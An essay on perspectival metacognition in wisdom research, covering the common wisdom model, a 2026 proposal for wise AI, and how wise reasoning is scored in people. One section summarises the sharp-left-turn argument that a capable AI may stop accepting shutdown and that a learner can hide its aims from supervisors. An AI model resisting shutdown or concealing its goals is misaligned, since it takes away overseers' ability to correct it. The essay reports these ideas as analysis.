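# Perspectival metacognition as a trainable, value-neutral core of wisdom

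## What perspectival metacognition is and what is claimed for it

Perspectival metacognition is a set of thinking skills for problems that involve several partly incompatible viewpoints. It includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, considering how a matter looks from other viewpoints, balancing the interests at stake, and fitting one's approach to the situation. The term belongs to the common wisdom model, which researchers led by Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, published in 2020. In that model, the skills are one half of wisdom and moral aspirations are the other. Psychologists have looked for ways to teach the skills to people, and *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) proposes building them into AI systems.

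Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, and psychologists usually divide it into monitoring and control. Monitoring is noticing how the thinking is going, as when a student senses the night before an exam that she never really understood chapter six. Control is acting on what one notices. The student might reread the chapter, or give it up and spend the evening on something she can still learn.

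Cases like these have a definite result to check against. The sum has one right total, and the exam will show whether the student learned chapter six. Perspectival metacognition is for problems that offer no such check. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether their father, who is eighty-four, should give up driving. The sister thinks he is a danger on the road. Monitoring, for her, might mean noticing that she has ridden in his car only twice this year, both times after dark, and that one bad fright affects everything she thinks about his driving. Control might mean talking to the neighbour who rides with him every week, or asking him how losing the car would affect his life, before she argues for anything. She may well keep her original view, but she will have a better idea of how confident she should be in it.

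*Navigating the unknown*, a recent review of wisdom research, describes perspectival metacognition as regulating when a person uses each of the proverbs, rules of thumb and exemplary stories they have learned from their culture. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice, and the skill is in recognizing which one fits the situation.

The concept has no sharp boundary. Grossmann's group illustrated it with a traveller who must catch a train to deliver the rings to a friend's wedding and can only get a ticket by stealing one from a distracted, wealthy-looking stranger. An unwise person applies only the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one also considers loyalty to the friend. Lees and Young (2020, *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*) objected that this is only a weighing of options, no more metacognitive than a diner's choice between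 tasty and healthy food. They are right about the example, since the traveller never examines her own thinking. They also objected that the group had limited the concept to thoughts about one's own mind and excluded "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Considering another viewpoint seems to require that ability.

### From expert knowledge to a common model

Psychologists began to study wisdom in earnest in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In an influential early programme, Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin defined it as expert knowledge about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", roughly, how lives go and how people conduct them. They gave participants a short problem and had them think aloud. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) reproduces one in which a fifteen-year-old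 girl wants to leave home immediately, and the participant has to say what one could consider and do. The Berlin group judged answers on factual knowledge, knowledge of how to handle such problems, attention to a person's stage of life and circumstances, tolerance of differing values, and the recognition and management of uncertainty. Any expert needs the first two, but the other three already look much like perspectival metacognition.

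Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory makes purpose central to wisdom. In his account, a wise person uses tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up without being explicitly taught, to balance their own interests with those of other people and the wider society, over the short and long term, for the common good. By this definition, someone who balances interests skilfully in order to swindle others is not wise.

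Other models followed. The sociologist Monika Ardelt made compassion one of three dimensions of wisdom. Grossmann's earlier wise-reasoning model included only humility, seeing others' perspectives, integrating them, and recognising uncertainty and change. The measures based on these models agreed poorly, and Glück and Weststrate put their correlations at no more than about .30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also list studies in which wisdom rises with age, falls with age, peaks in midlife, dips in midlife, or is unrelated to age. Because there is no independent standard for who is wise, nobody could use the data to show which measure was right.

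In July 2019 a group of these researchers, who called themselves the Wisdom Task Force, met in Toronto to settle what they could, guided by a survey of scientists who study wisdom and related subjects. *Wisdom in the digital age*, a paper on wise conduct online, quotes the finding that "moral aspirations and certain aspects of meta-cognition" were the most common features across researchers' definitions and measures. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) report in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* that none of the researchers surveyed thought emotional intelligence sufficient for wisdom and only a few thought it necessary, so the task force left it out.

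The meeting produced a definition of wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing". Journal Entries' podcast episode page, *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*, quotes this phrase from the 2020 paper. The excellence is perspectival metacognition, which the task force described as monitoring one's understanding and reasoning on problems that affect other people. A University of Waterloo announcement lists four skills: humility about one's knowledge, adapting to context, engaging multiple viewpoints, and trying to balance them. The moral grounding consists of aspirations to balance one's own interests with those of others, pursue the truth, and keep a shared humanity in view.

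Judith Glück, a psychologist at the University of Klagenfurt who has studied wisdom for more than twenty years, accepted the task force's core but doubted that it covers all of wisdom. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), she writes that she could produce an answer to someone's life problem that would probably score as wise, but that she still sometimes yells and slams doors. She thinks the task force described wise reasoning, and that wise behaviour also requires controlling one's emotions. She also called the result a "common-denominator model". A survey that keeps only what everyone agrees on will lose whatever only some schools have noticed. Her view is supported by an earlier poll, in which Dilip Jeste and colleagues (2010) had 30 experts rate 47 characteristics for their importance to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of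 one's knowledge was rated highest at 8.8, but emotional regulation got 8.0, close behind ethical conduct at 8.2.

A later survey, *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey* (Grossmann, 2021), questioned researchers in psychology, moral philosophy, education and cognitive science, and gives a better idea of how much of the model other scholars accept. The 107 respondents who selected characteristics of wisdom most often chose openness to diverse perspectives, pursuit of truth and awareness of the limits of knowledge. Declarative knowledge, which is similar to the factual knowledge that came first in the Berlin criteria, ranked at the bottom with humour. Respondents disagreed about morality. Of the 135 who answered, almost half called it necessary for wisdom and about a quarter called it a precursor. Only 43 of 152 respondents knew the common wisdom model. They mostly endorsed its metacognitive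 half, but some found the moral half underdeveloped and others found it irrelevant. Grossmann warned that the sample was not representative and that using an English-only questionnaire had probably skewed it. Even so, the metacognitive skills seem to be the part of the model that its readers dispute least.

### Core, trainable, neutral

To call perspectival metacognition a trainable, value-neutral core of wisdom is to make three claims at once, and different people hold them.

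The most widely shared claim is that these skills are at the core of wisdom, usually with the condition that wisdom also requires moral grounding. In *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, a reply to their critics, Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) kept both the metacognitive and the moral components. Glück agrees that perspectival thinking is central and also adds moral grounding. Justin Brienza, a member of the task force, came nearest to dropping the condition. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, he remained doubtful whether wisdom requires moral grounding "even in theory".

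Many researchers think people can learn these skills. Grossmann presented the common wisdom model as a starting point for interventions against foolishness. *Navigating the unknown* surveys methods ranging from brief prompts to slow habit formation. In an article on the University of Chicago's *Wisdom in the News* page, Ardelt says that people can become wiser by practising reflection, humility, compassion and listening to other points of view. Since she includes compassion, she is not claiming that the thinking skills alone would be enough. Johnson and colleagues hope that machines can learn the skills too.

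Neutrality is harder to pin on anyone, partly because the word covers three different things.

A skill is neutral in definition if it can be stated and scored without naming any good end. For example, a driving examiner can score a parallel park by the car's distance from the kerb, whatever the purpose of the trip. Sternberg's balance theory is not neutral in this sense, because its definition of wisdom includes the common good. The task force's account of perspectival metacognition seems neutral, at least on its face. It mentions consequences for other people, but a con artist's problems have those too. Viewpoint balancing is less clearly neutral, since whoever scores it may have to decide whose interests count and what a decent balance would be.

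A skill is neutral in use if it serves any ends equally well. Being able to read a train timetable, for example, helps a burglar as much as a nurse. Aristotle called a general capacity of this sort *deinotes*, or cleverness. Kristjánsson and colleagues explain that it is the ability to find the actions that will achieve whatever goal a person has, and that it is praised when the goal is fine and called unscrupulousness when the goal is base. A skill that helps everybody may still not be neutral, because it could help honest people more.

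A skill is neutral in effect if acquiring it does not change a person's goals. For example, someone who learns to touch-type writes letters faster but still wants to write to the same people.

Evidence for neutrality in one of these senses is not evidence for it in the others. For example, a teacher could score a listening exercise by counting how many of an opponent's points each pupil repeats correctly. This scoring assumes nothing about which ends are good, but a year of such exercises might still lead pupils to care about people they used to ignore.

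Lees and Young pointed out that if the two halves of the common wisdom model are independent, some people will be high in the skills and low in the aspirations. They called such people "Machiavellian-like social manipulators". That would be close to neutrality in use, but they offered it as one reading of a paper that elsewhere says each half causally affects the other. Johnson and colleagues want to align machines to the right strategies "rather than to the 'right' values", which sounds like neutrality in definition. Yet they also expect wise machines to lean toward the common good, because people with these skills do, and they list as an open question whether someone could turn a wise AI to malicious ends. None of these authors defends the whole thesis.

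### Why skills might converge while ends do not

The best reason to think that a thinking skill could be both learnable and value-neutral comes from outside wisdom research. A smuggler and a coastguard who work the same shore both need to know the tides. If either misreads the tide table, their boat runs aground, whatever its purpose. Such mistakes lead both of them toward the same true beliefs, so after enough seasons they will agree about the tides, however differently they began. Learning the tides gives the smuggler no reason to adopt the coastguard's view of smuggling.

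Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) bases a warning about artificial intelligence on this asymmetry. Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow into which things roll from many starting points. Many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. But the well has a "free parameter", the goal the system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable pulls that goal toward what the system's makers want. Soares therefore expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities carry over to situations far from its training but its good behaviour does not.

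The main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced animals that reason very well but don't want as many descendants as possible. People eat because they enjoy food, and they invented condoms, which prevent pregnancy. Soares notes that clever people are keen to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their pleasures with a calculation of genetic fitness.

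In the post, Soares imagines a company that trains a system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let its operators shut it down. He predicts that as the system grows more capable, it will still avoid wishful thinking but will no longer be willing to be shut down. Wishful thinking is a failure of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and it hinders every agent regardless of its goals, while accepting shutdown gets in the way of nearly any goal.

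This is an argument from one historical case and an analogy, and Soares says he is summarising a position more than proving it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will act and how closely people will supervise them, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Supervision matters to the argument because people constantly get feedback on their aims from parents, neighbours and courts. But communities disagree about which aims to punish, and a learner can avoid punishment just as well by hiding an aim as by giving it up. Concealment gives no such protection from physical feedback, such as the effects of misjudging the tide.

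Even if Soares is right, two gaps remain between his argument and a neutral core of wisdom. The argument covers only skills whose failures can be recognised, and failures of wisdom can be hard to recognise. Glück and Weststrate think behaviour should count as wise when it has the right characteristics, whether or not things turn out well, because some situations have no good outcome. In the case of the elderly father, the sister would learn something about her estimate of the danger from a year of accidents or safe driving, but very little about how much weight his independence deserved.

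The other gap is that convergence on a skill does not make its effects neutral. Soares himself thinks that growing capability breaks restraints imposed by training, because a more capable system is better at detecting how those restraints obstruct its goals. Its conduct may change a great deal while its ultimate goal stays the same. In people, practice in seeing a quarrel from the other side could instead change what they want from it.

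So each skill has to be examined separately. The first question is whether learners who start in different places get enough feedback on the skill to end up with the same thing, as they do with the tides. The second is whether acquiring the skill leaves a person's or a machine's aims unchanged.

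## How the proposal for wise machines works

Samuel Johnson, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the proposal for wise machines with Grossmann and nine other researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They posted it as a preprint in November 2024 and, after heavy revision, published it in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. It is an opinion article and reports no experiments. In the University of Waterloo's statement about the paper, *How to make wise AI systems*, Grossmann says that breaking wisdom down into specific strategies gives engineers something concrete to build, whereas before it had seemed too philosophical to formalise for machines.

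### Problems that no calculation will settle

Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by its function, which is to deal with intractable problems, those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. "If we lived in a textbook," they write, "we would not need wisdom", because every problem would have a correct answer and come with the information needed to find it. They illustrate wisdom with three invented people. Willa's children are fighting about money, and she explains why they should compromise for now and protect their relationship. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost the election and considers what might have caused it.

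They name seven ways for a problem to be intractable, and one problem may combine several. Two of the seven concern what a person wants. In an incommensurable problem, the values at stake have no common scale, as when Willa's children have to trade money against closeness. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023), an earlier paper on decision-making, illustrates this with a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. Neither career is clearly better. If they were exactly equal, the smallest improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the clarinettist's salary rises by 1 per cent, the job is clearly better than it was and still not clearly better than law. So the two careers are not equal, but good in different ways.

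In a transformative problem, the outcome changes what the person wants. The 2023 paper's example is having a first child, because parenthood changes the priorities that a couple use to decide whether to become parents.

Four more kinds of problem concern what will happen. Under radical uncertainty, nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Ron, for example, cannot list everything that might make a campaign fail. A chaotic problem depends so heavily on its starting conditions that tiny measurement errors ruin the forecast, as with the weather a month from now. In a nonstationary problem, the underlying process keeps changing. Nobody can state the chance of dying from a mutating virus six months from now, because the virus's properties will have changed by then. An out-of-distribution problem, like Daphne's with her patient, lies far outside a person's experience.

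The remaining kind is computationally explosive. The best response exists, but calculating it would take an unrealistic amount of computing. For example, a planner considering every combination of 50 yes-or-no uncertainties faces more than a quadrillion cases.

People can learn much more from some of these problems than from others. Ron finds out on election night whether his candidate lost, and after twenty campaigns he can check how often the real cause of a defeat was on his list. The clarinettist may be happy in music, but she won't learn from that whether law would have been worse. Daphne's problem hardly seems intractable, since a colleague down the corridor has the missing knowledge. Different learners could plausibly come to handle Ron's and Daphne's problems the same way by learning from results. It is harder to see what would lead them to handle the clarinettist's problem the same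 way.

### Two levels of strategy

An object-level strategy is a way of producing a candidate answer. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information, such as "prioritize family relationships" for Willa and "avoid the worst-case scenario" for Ron. A heuristic can sometimes beat a full analysis because an elaborate model also fits chance details of past cases, which distort its forecasts. This is called overfitting. Other object-level strategies are narratives, which are causal stories a person builds about the situation, and decision technologies, which are formal procedures like the risk-scoring algorithms Daphne consults.

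Someone with many of these can still act foolishly. *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (Grossmann and Johnson, 2025), a companion paper on human decisions, argues that mental shortcuts and imitating admired people often fail when a problem is ill-defined or a decision is transformative. It also calls metacognition "not a cure-all".

Under the proposal, machines would use metacognition in three ways. The first is to seek inputs, as Ron must when he checks whether he has the facts his scenarios depend on. The second is to settle conflicts between strategies. Daphne, for example, must choose between "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts." The third is to monitor outcomes for results that make no sense. Willa would question her usual advice to compromise if one child were taking advantage of the other.

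Willa's check already requires some ethics, because she cannot recognise exploitation without some view of what her children owe each other. By contrast, a clerk can spot a negative age in a spreadsheet knowing only that ages are positive.

Johnson and colleagues list six metacognitive strategies for doing these jobs. Three are mainly about knowledge. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Scenario flexibility means considering different ways events could unfold, as Ron does. Context adaptability means identifying the features that make a situation like or unlike others. The other three have a social side. Epistemic deference means being willing to defer to other people's expertise. Perspective seeking means drawing on several perspectives for the information each offers, as Daphne does when she wants to learn something. Viewpoint balancing is easily confused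 with perspective seeking, but it means recognising and integrating conflicting interests, as Willa does when her children want different things.

Daphne's case goes through most of the loop. She shows intellectual humility when she realises that she does not understand her patient's symptoms and that her usual strategies are therefore not appropriate. She then seeks another perspective by asking the junior colleague, which gives her new information and a second opinion that may conflict with her own. Before choosing between the two opinions, she uses context adaptability to consider whether something unusual about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant. She decides that it does not and adopts his view, which is epistemic deference.

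The published example stops there, before Daphne monitors the outcome. She might do that by checking whether her colleague's explanation fits the test results and, later, whether the patient improves. Scenario flexibility would help her plan in case the treatment fails. She would need viewpoint balancing only if interests conflicted, for instance if the patient wanted to go home and his family wanted him to stay.

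Daphne's main difficulty is deciding how much her patient's peculiarities matter. The proposal names this step but gives no method for getting it right. If she is too humble, she will defer to any colleague who seems confident, and if she isn't humble enough, she will ignore the one who knows the patient. The metacognitive strategies can conflict just as the object-level ones do, and there is no third level for resolving those conflicts.

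Johnson and colleagues suspect that evolution built metacognitive abilities into the human brain because they are useful in every context. They think people learn most object-level strategies, which vary so much with the situation, from experience and from each other. They offer this as a starting point and acknowledge that culture and upbringing also shape metacognition. If they are right, it would help explain why people with very different customs might manage them in similar ways.

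They are less sure that machines would develop the same skills. Humans use metacognition largely to save scarce mental effort, and a machine with abundant computing power might rationally put far more effort into each decision. But computing costs money and machines also have to act on incomplete information, so the same shortcuts may be useful to them.

Johnson and colleagues concentrate on metacognition because they think current AI is weakest there. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often produce an invented answer instead of "I don't know", and their estimates of their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence are inaccurate. The studies cited for this date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI more robust, easier to explain, more cooperative and safer. A robust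 system would reject wildly inconsistent methods for similar cases and lower its confidence in unfamiliar cases. A cooperative system would find out what its human partner can do before relying on them.

Much of this seems value-neutral, since it would help a fraudster's machine as well as a hospital's. Better performance is therefore not enough to show that wise machines would be safe.

### Aligning machines to strategies instead of values

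Johnson and colleagues define AI alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their human users intend. They illustrate the danger of failure with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable of an AI that maximises paper clips by turning the Earth into them and killing everyone in its way. Designers are likely to specify goals wrongly or choose goals that later become obsolete, and a powerful system that aggressively pursues the wrong goal could be hard to stop.

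The proposal is to align machines with the right object-level and metacognitive strategies rather than with values, mainly because people disagree about values. Some think generative AI should only give accurate information, and others think it should also avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Cultures and religions differ over happiness and liberty. Even people who agree on promoting well-being have to decide whether to raise the average or the total, or to care for the whole biosphere.

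Values also change, and have changed profoundly even in recent history. Johnson and colleagues worry that aligning AI to current values would establish those values as the right ones and stall social progress. An AI aligned to the prevailing values of 1750, for example, would have helped to enforce slavery in much of the world.

These are good reasons not to write a single moral code into a machine, but weaker reasons to think that strategies avoid the problem. People also disagree about strategies, such as deference to elders, one of the paper's examples of folk wisdom. The appeal to progress also depends on a value, because values can change for the worse and someone has to judge which changes are improvements. Still, strategies like humility have a real advantage, because a system built to allow for its own errors leaves room for people to correct it.

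The paper's one worked case is a bias toward inaction, an object-level strategy in which an AI does not take an action that risks harm according to any one of several possibly conflicting human norms. Metacognition regulates this strategy, because the system has to learn what the conflicting perspectives are and avoid overconfidence. The designer appears not to have chosen any values, because the system learns what people consider harmful, much as an anthropologist would, and avoids those actions.

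The word "harm" makes the rule hard to apply. Suppose a hospital's AI must decide whether to order a blood transfusion for an unconscious patient who is a Jehovah's Witness. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse transfusions on religious grounds, so the transfusion is a harm by their norms, but letting the patient bleed to death is a harm by ordinary medical norms. If failing to act can count as harm, the rule forbids both options. If only actions count, the rule gives an answer, but the designer has taken a side on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, a long-running dispute in moral philosophy. Even a system that understood both perspectives perfectly might not be able to decide what to do.

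Someone also has to decide which norms count. Some people think marriage between castes is harmful. If their norm is on the list, an AI that books wedding halls would have to turn away couples from different castes. A designer who leaves it off is making a value judgment. Deciding how much risk is too much also requires a value judgment, since almost anything a person does, including driving to the shops, risks some harm by somebody's standards.

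Knowing what people consider harmful gives a system no reason to avoid it. A con artist, for example, may carefully study what his victims care about. The rule restrains a machine only if the machine is disposed to avoid harm, and that disposition is a goal, even if a minimal and cautious one. So the definition of the bias toward inaction is not neutral, because it has to name something to avoid. The metacognitive part, finding out which norms people hold and how confident to be about them, might still be neutral.

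The proposal could still be useful. A designer who adopts the rule does not have to decide whether happiness matters more than liberty, and people with very different moral views might all accept a machine that holds back when some of them object. But the machine would not be value-neutral, because it would have a small set of values that many people could share.

Johnson and colleagues do not expect reasoning inside the machine to be enough, so they also propose including AI systems as a new kind of agent within institutions such as governments and markets. These institutions already deal with an alignment problem among humans, ideally by channelling conflicting interests in productive directions. The values of humans and machines could then develop toward what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular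 cases until the two fit. This partly answers the question about harm, because a legislature or a hospital ethics committee could decide which norms count with more authority than an engineer has. But it would still have to choose values, and the machine's metacognition would not make that choice for it.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The preprint was more critical of alignment, which Johnson and colleagues wrote may not be "a feasible or even desirable engineering goal". They argued that people do not always prioritize following norms, that norms vary sharply across cultures, and that even universally shared norms could be morally wrong. They suggested that wise reasoning might be a conceptually cleaner target, and an easier one in practice.

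By 2026 they were proposing to engineer wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". According to the published abstract, the resulting AI would be safer because it risks "fewer misaligned goals with human users", and the University of Waterloo statement lists better alignment with users' goals among the benefits. They now seem to oppose fixing a machine's values in advance, but they still want machines whose goals fit their users' goals.

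The preprint proposed aligning machines to metacognitive strategies alone, but the published paper adds object-level strategies. This is more workable, because metacognitive strategies are useless to a machine that has no object-level strategies to manage. But it makes neutrality harder to defend, because an object-level strategy such as "prioritize family relationships" is plainly also a value.

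Other claims became more cautious. The preprint's answer to whether wiser machines might have unintended consequences, as smarter ones might, was "Plausibly, the answer is 'no.'" The published answer is "Perhaps not", for the same reason, that wise people lean toward the common good. In a draft from May 2025, explainability comes "for free" with metacognition under one account of the human mind. The published paper drops that phrase and cites evidence that models make up explanations that do not match their reasoning. In the same draft, heuristics "outperform analytic optimization", but in the published paper they only "sometimes" do.

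One addition is more confident. The preprint gave two replies to the fear that an attempt at wise AI might fail or turn out badly for humans, and the published version adds that AI will remain a collaborative tool in the medium term and will not act autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening, which describes AI systems as "increasingly" acting as agents in the world. The paper's boldest claim, that whatever form wise AI takes, "it must surely be preferable to folly", stayed in through all the revisions.

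The most important change for the question of neutrality concerns how much of wisdom the skills cover. The May 2025 draft included moral grounding in a table comparing psychologists' theories. In 2026, Johnson and colleagues state that metacognition is central to wisdom but "does not exhaust it". If wisdom requires morality, a machine could have all six strategies and still not be wise. Scholars who doubt this requirement think moral behaviour results from wise judgement or reinforces it, according to *The moral blueprint is not necessary for STEM wisdom*, a preprint on science education.

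## How wise reasoning is scored in people, and whether practice raises the score

Researchers need a way to measure perspectival metacognition before they can show that practice improves it. The problems it is meant for have no agreed answers, so researchers score how a person reasoned and call what they measure "wise reasoning". Most of the evidence comes from two instruments. In one, trained raters score what people write about a conflict, and in the other, people report on their own thinking.

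### Raters and questionnaires

In *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021), participants recalled a recent quarrel or irritating encounter, reflected on it for at least thirty seconds and wrote at least a paragraph about their thoughts. Two raters, who did not know the hypothesis or which group a writer belonged to, scored each response from 1 to 5 on five themes: intellectual humility, recognition that things may change, other people's perspectives, the search for a compromise, and concern with resolving the conflict. A theme got a 1 if it never came up, a 2 for one passing mention, a 3 for several passing mentions, a 4 for one mention developed in depth, and a 5 for two or more such developed mentions.

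Suppose a man writes about an argument with his flatmate over dirty dishes. He gets a 2 for perspectives if he remarks that she had probably had a long shift, and a 4 if he also works out how the kitchen looked to her when she came home at midnight. If he writes only that she is lazy, he gets a 1 on every theme, whether or not she is lazy.

Scores clustered near the bottom of the scale, and the raters hardly ever gave a 3 or a 5. A higher score therefore usually means the writer brought up a theme they would otherwise have left out, or developed one they would otherwise have only mentioned.

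Rating essays is slow and expensive, so Brienza, Kung and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*. Respondents recall one recent conflict, usually with a friend or colleague, and answer questions about where they were and what they thought and felt. These questions are meant to help them remember the actual event rather than just describe the person they would like to be. They then rate 21 statements about what they did during the conflict, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

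| What the statements cover | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's perspectives | 4 | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" |
| Change and multiple outcomes | 4 | "Believed the situation could lead to a number of different outcomes" |
| Intellectual humility | 4 | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" |
| Compromise and resolution | 5 | "Considered first whether a compromise was possible in resolving the situation" |
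| An outsider's view | 4 | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" |

Neither instrument measures whether the person's judgment was right. The man with the dirty dishes would score well if he considered his flatmate's long shift and double-checked his opinion, even if he still concluded that she left the dishes when his brother did. A person could also get a higher score from a rater just by learning which considerations to mention, and a language model could easily do the same.

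Both instruments also favour some ways of ending a conflict over others. One item on the questionnaire is "Viewed it as very important that we resolve the situation". A woman who has stopped speaking to a brother who stole from their mother would probably give herself a 1, and she may be right not to want a resolution. Grossmann and colleagues call the search for conflict resolution the "moral-aspiration component" of their score. So the total score is not defined neutrally, although some of its parts, such as humility, might be.

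### How far to trust a score

Brienza and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 4,463 people in ten samples. They worried that people who overrate themselves would also overrate their wisdom. Scores on three older questionnaires, which ask people how they behave in general, correlated between .17 and .40 with measures of self-deception and image management. For the new questionnaire, the correlations were between −.05 and .07. The difference seems to arise because the new questionnaire asks about a particular event. When the researchers reworded some items to ask about general habits, the correlations rose to .17 for self-deception and .30 for image management.

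Agreement between the questionnaire and raters was weaker. Participants in one sample read a summary of the 2014 conflict over Crimea, wrote down their thoughts about it and rated their own reasoning. Raters then scored the written responses. People who rated themselves one standard deviation above average received scores from raters that were, on average, only about a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-reports and observers' ratings agree about this well on other psychological traits. Even so, a finding based on one measure may not hold for the other.

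Scores also vary a good deal within the same person. In the month-long diary experiment by Grossmann and colleagues, raters' scores from the two laboratory sessions correlated at .48. Scores on the questionnaire also correlated at .48 when 290 people filled it in again at least two years later, but at only .31 when people described two different kinds of conflict.

Averaging over several conflicts gives a more reliable estimate. If scores from single conflicts correlate at r, the average over k conflicts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), the Spearman-Brown formula. With r at .31, three conflicts give a reliability of .57, and it takes six to pass .70. Brienza and colleagues suggested three measurements over at least two kinds of situation as a practical compromise. Most of the experiments below used one conflict per measurement, which can be enough to compare the averages of large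 groups but gives little information about any one person.

Some of this variation depends on the situation. People reported wiser reasoning in conflicts with friends than in conflicts with colleagues. They also reported wiser reasoning in conflicts they considered more serious. Men in the North American samples reported wiser reasoning when the other person was a woman. To tell whether a pupil had become wiser, a teacher would have to check that the pupil's score hadn't changed just because the conflict was of a different kind.

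### One skill or several

The questionnaire produces a single total because its designers assumed that a general tendency to reason wisely influences responses to all five kinds of statement. Psychologists call such a tendency a latent trait because they cannot observe it directly. They infer it from its supposed effects, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. Brienza and colleagues got the best fit from a model with five factors and one general factor above them, although simpler models also fitted acceptably.

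Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, tested the assumption more directly. Over a year, 499 North American adults repeatedly described adverse experiences and rated their own use of four features of wise reasoning: intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective taking, and the search for a compromise. A network model, in which the features are distinct and connect directly to one another, fitted the ratings better than latent-trait models did. For example, wondering why a neighbour is angry may make you notice that you have never asked her, and asking her may suggest a compromise, but general wisdom does not have to lie behind all three steps.

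They also found that people's use of the features was less stable over time than their personality traits or well-being, and that differences between people did not follow the same pattern as changes within one person. The same thing happens in typing. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, even if humble people tend to be good at taking perspectives, making someone humbler might not improve her perspective taking.

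The network result counts against the idea that the core of wisdom is one underlying ability, so that a course which strengthened it would improve all the skills together. It does not count against using "core" to mean the features that most accounts of wisdom share, because that claim came from surveys of researchers, not from correlations between scores. The evidence is also limited, since participants rated their own thinking and a good fit for the network model does not prove that one feature causes another. Still, anyone who claims that practice improves the core of wisdom should now have to say which skills improved.

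### Wiser about other people's problems

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this tendency after the biblical king, who was famous for his good advice but managed his own life badly. They asked half of a group of 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships to imagine that their own partner had been unfaithful, and the other half to imagine that their best friend's partner had. The students then said how important it was to have more information, how much they had considered the other people involved, how important it was to search for a compromise, and how many ways they thought things could turn out. Those thinking about a friend scored one standard deviation higher.

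In a second experiment, with 120 students, the researchers told some participants to think about the infidelity using their own name and third-person pronouns. A student called Anna, for instance, would ask why Anna was feeling this way. Psychologists call this self-distancing. Students who distanced themselves from their own betrayal scored about as well as those thinking about a friend's. A third experiment produced similar results in adults aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80.

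Since changing a pronoun was enough, the students apparently already knew how to reason this way but didn't do it when they were hurt. Training may therefore work more by helping people remember to use the skill than by teaching it.

Some of the questions also favored particular values. In the second experiment, students scored higher if they agreed that people should generally be ready to put the relationship's well-being above their own interests, but someone whose partner has just confessed to an affair may have good reasons to disagree.

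Later research suggests that the effect is real but smaller. A meta-analysis, *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (2023), combined 20 samples from six papers and found an average difference of 0.317 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.209 to 0.424. A difference of that size means that a randomly chosen person thinking about a friend's conflict has about a 59 per cent chance of outscoring one thinking about their own, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The average was 0.475 in smaller samples and 0.222 in larger ones. This pattern can appear when small studies that find no effect go unpublished, but there were too few papers to test for that.

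Some of the research also measures how useful people think a strategy would be, rather than whether they use it. Most people know that listening would help, but many still don't listen. In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) asked 399 people to recall a troubled relationship, either their own or a friend's, and rate how useful each strategy on the questionnaire would be for resolving it. The average rating was 3.73 for friends' conflicts and 3.50 for people's own.

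It is unclear whether the paradox holds everywhere. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, expected it to be weaker in China, where people may experience a close friend's troubles as partly their own and so get less distance from them. In their first study, which also used ratings of usefulness, 239 Americans averaged 3.74 for a friend's conflict and 3.58 for their own, while 230 Chinese participants averaged 3.97 and 3.92. The gap was smaller in China, as expected, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = .33), so the finding that only Americans show the paradox is exploratory. A second study of 378 people produced similar averages, but the researchers analysed the two countries separately, and a significant result in only one country does not show that the countries differ.

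In their third study, 321 Chinese adults first recalled either an experience that had filled them with awe, such as a magnificent landscape, or an ordinary activity. Awe raised scores for friends' conflicts only, and the paradox appeared in a group that otherwise didn't show it. This makes the usual explanation harder to accept, because awe is supposed to draw attention away from the self and so might be expected to help people with their own conflicts.

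### Practice with a diary

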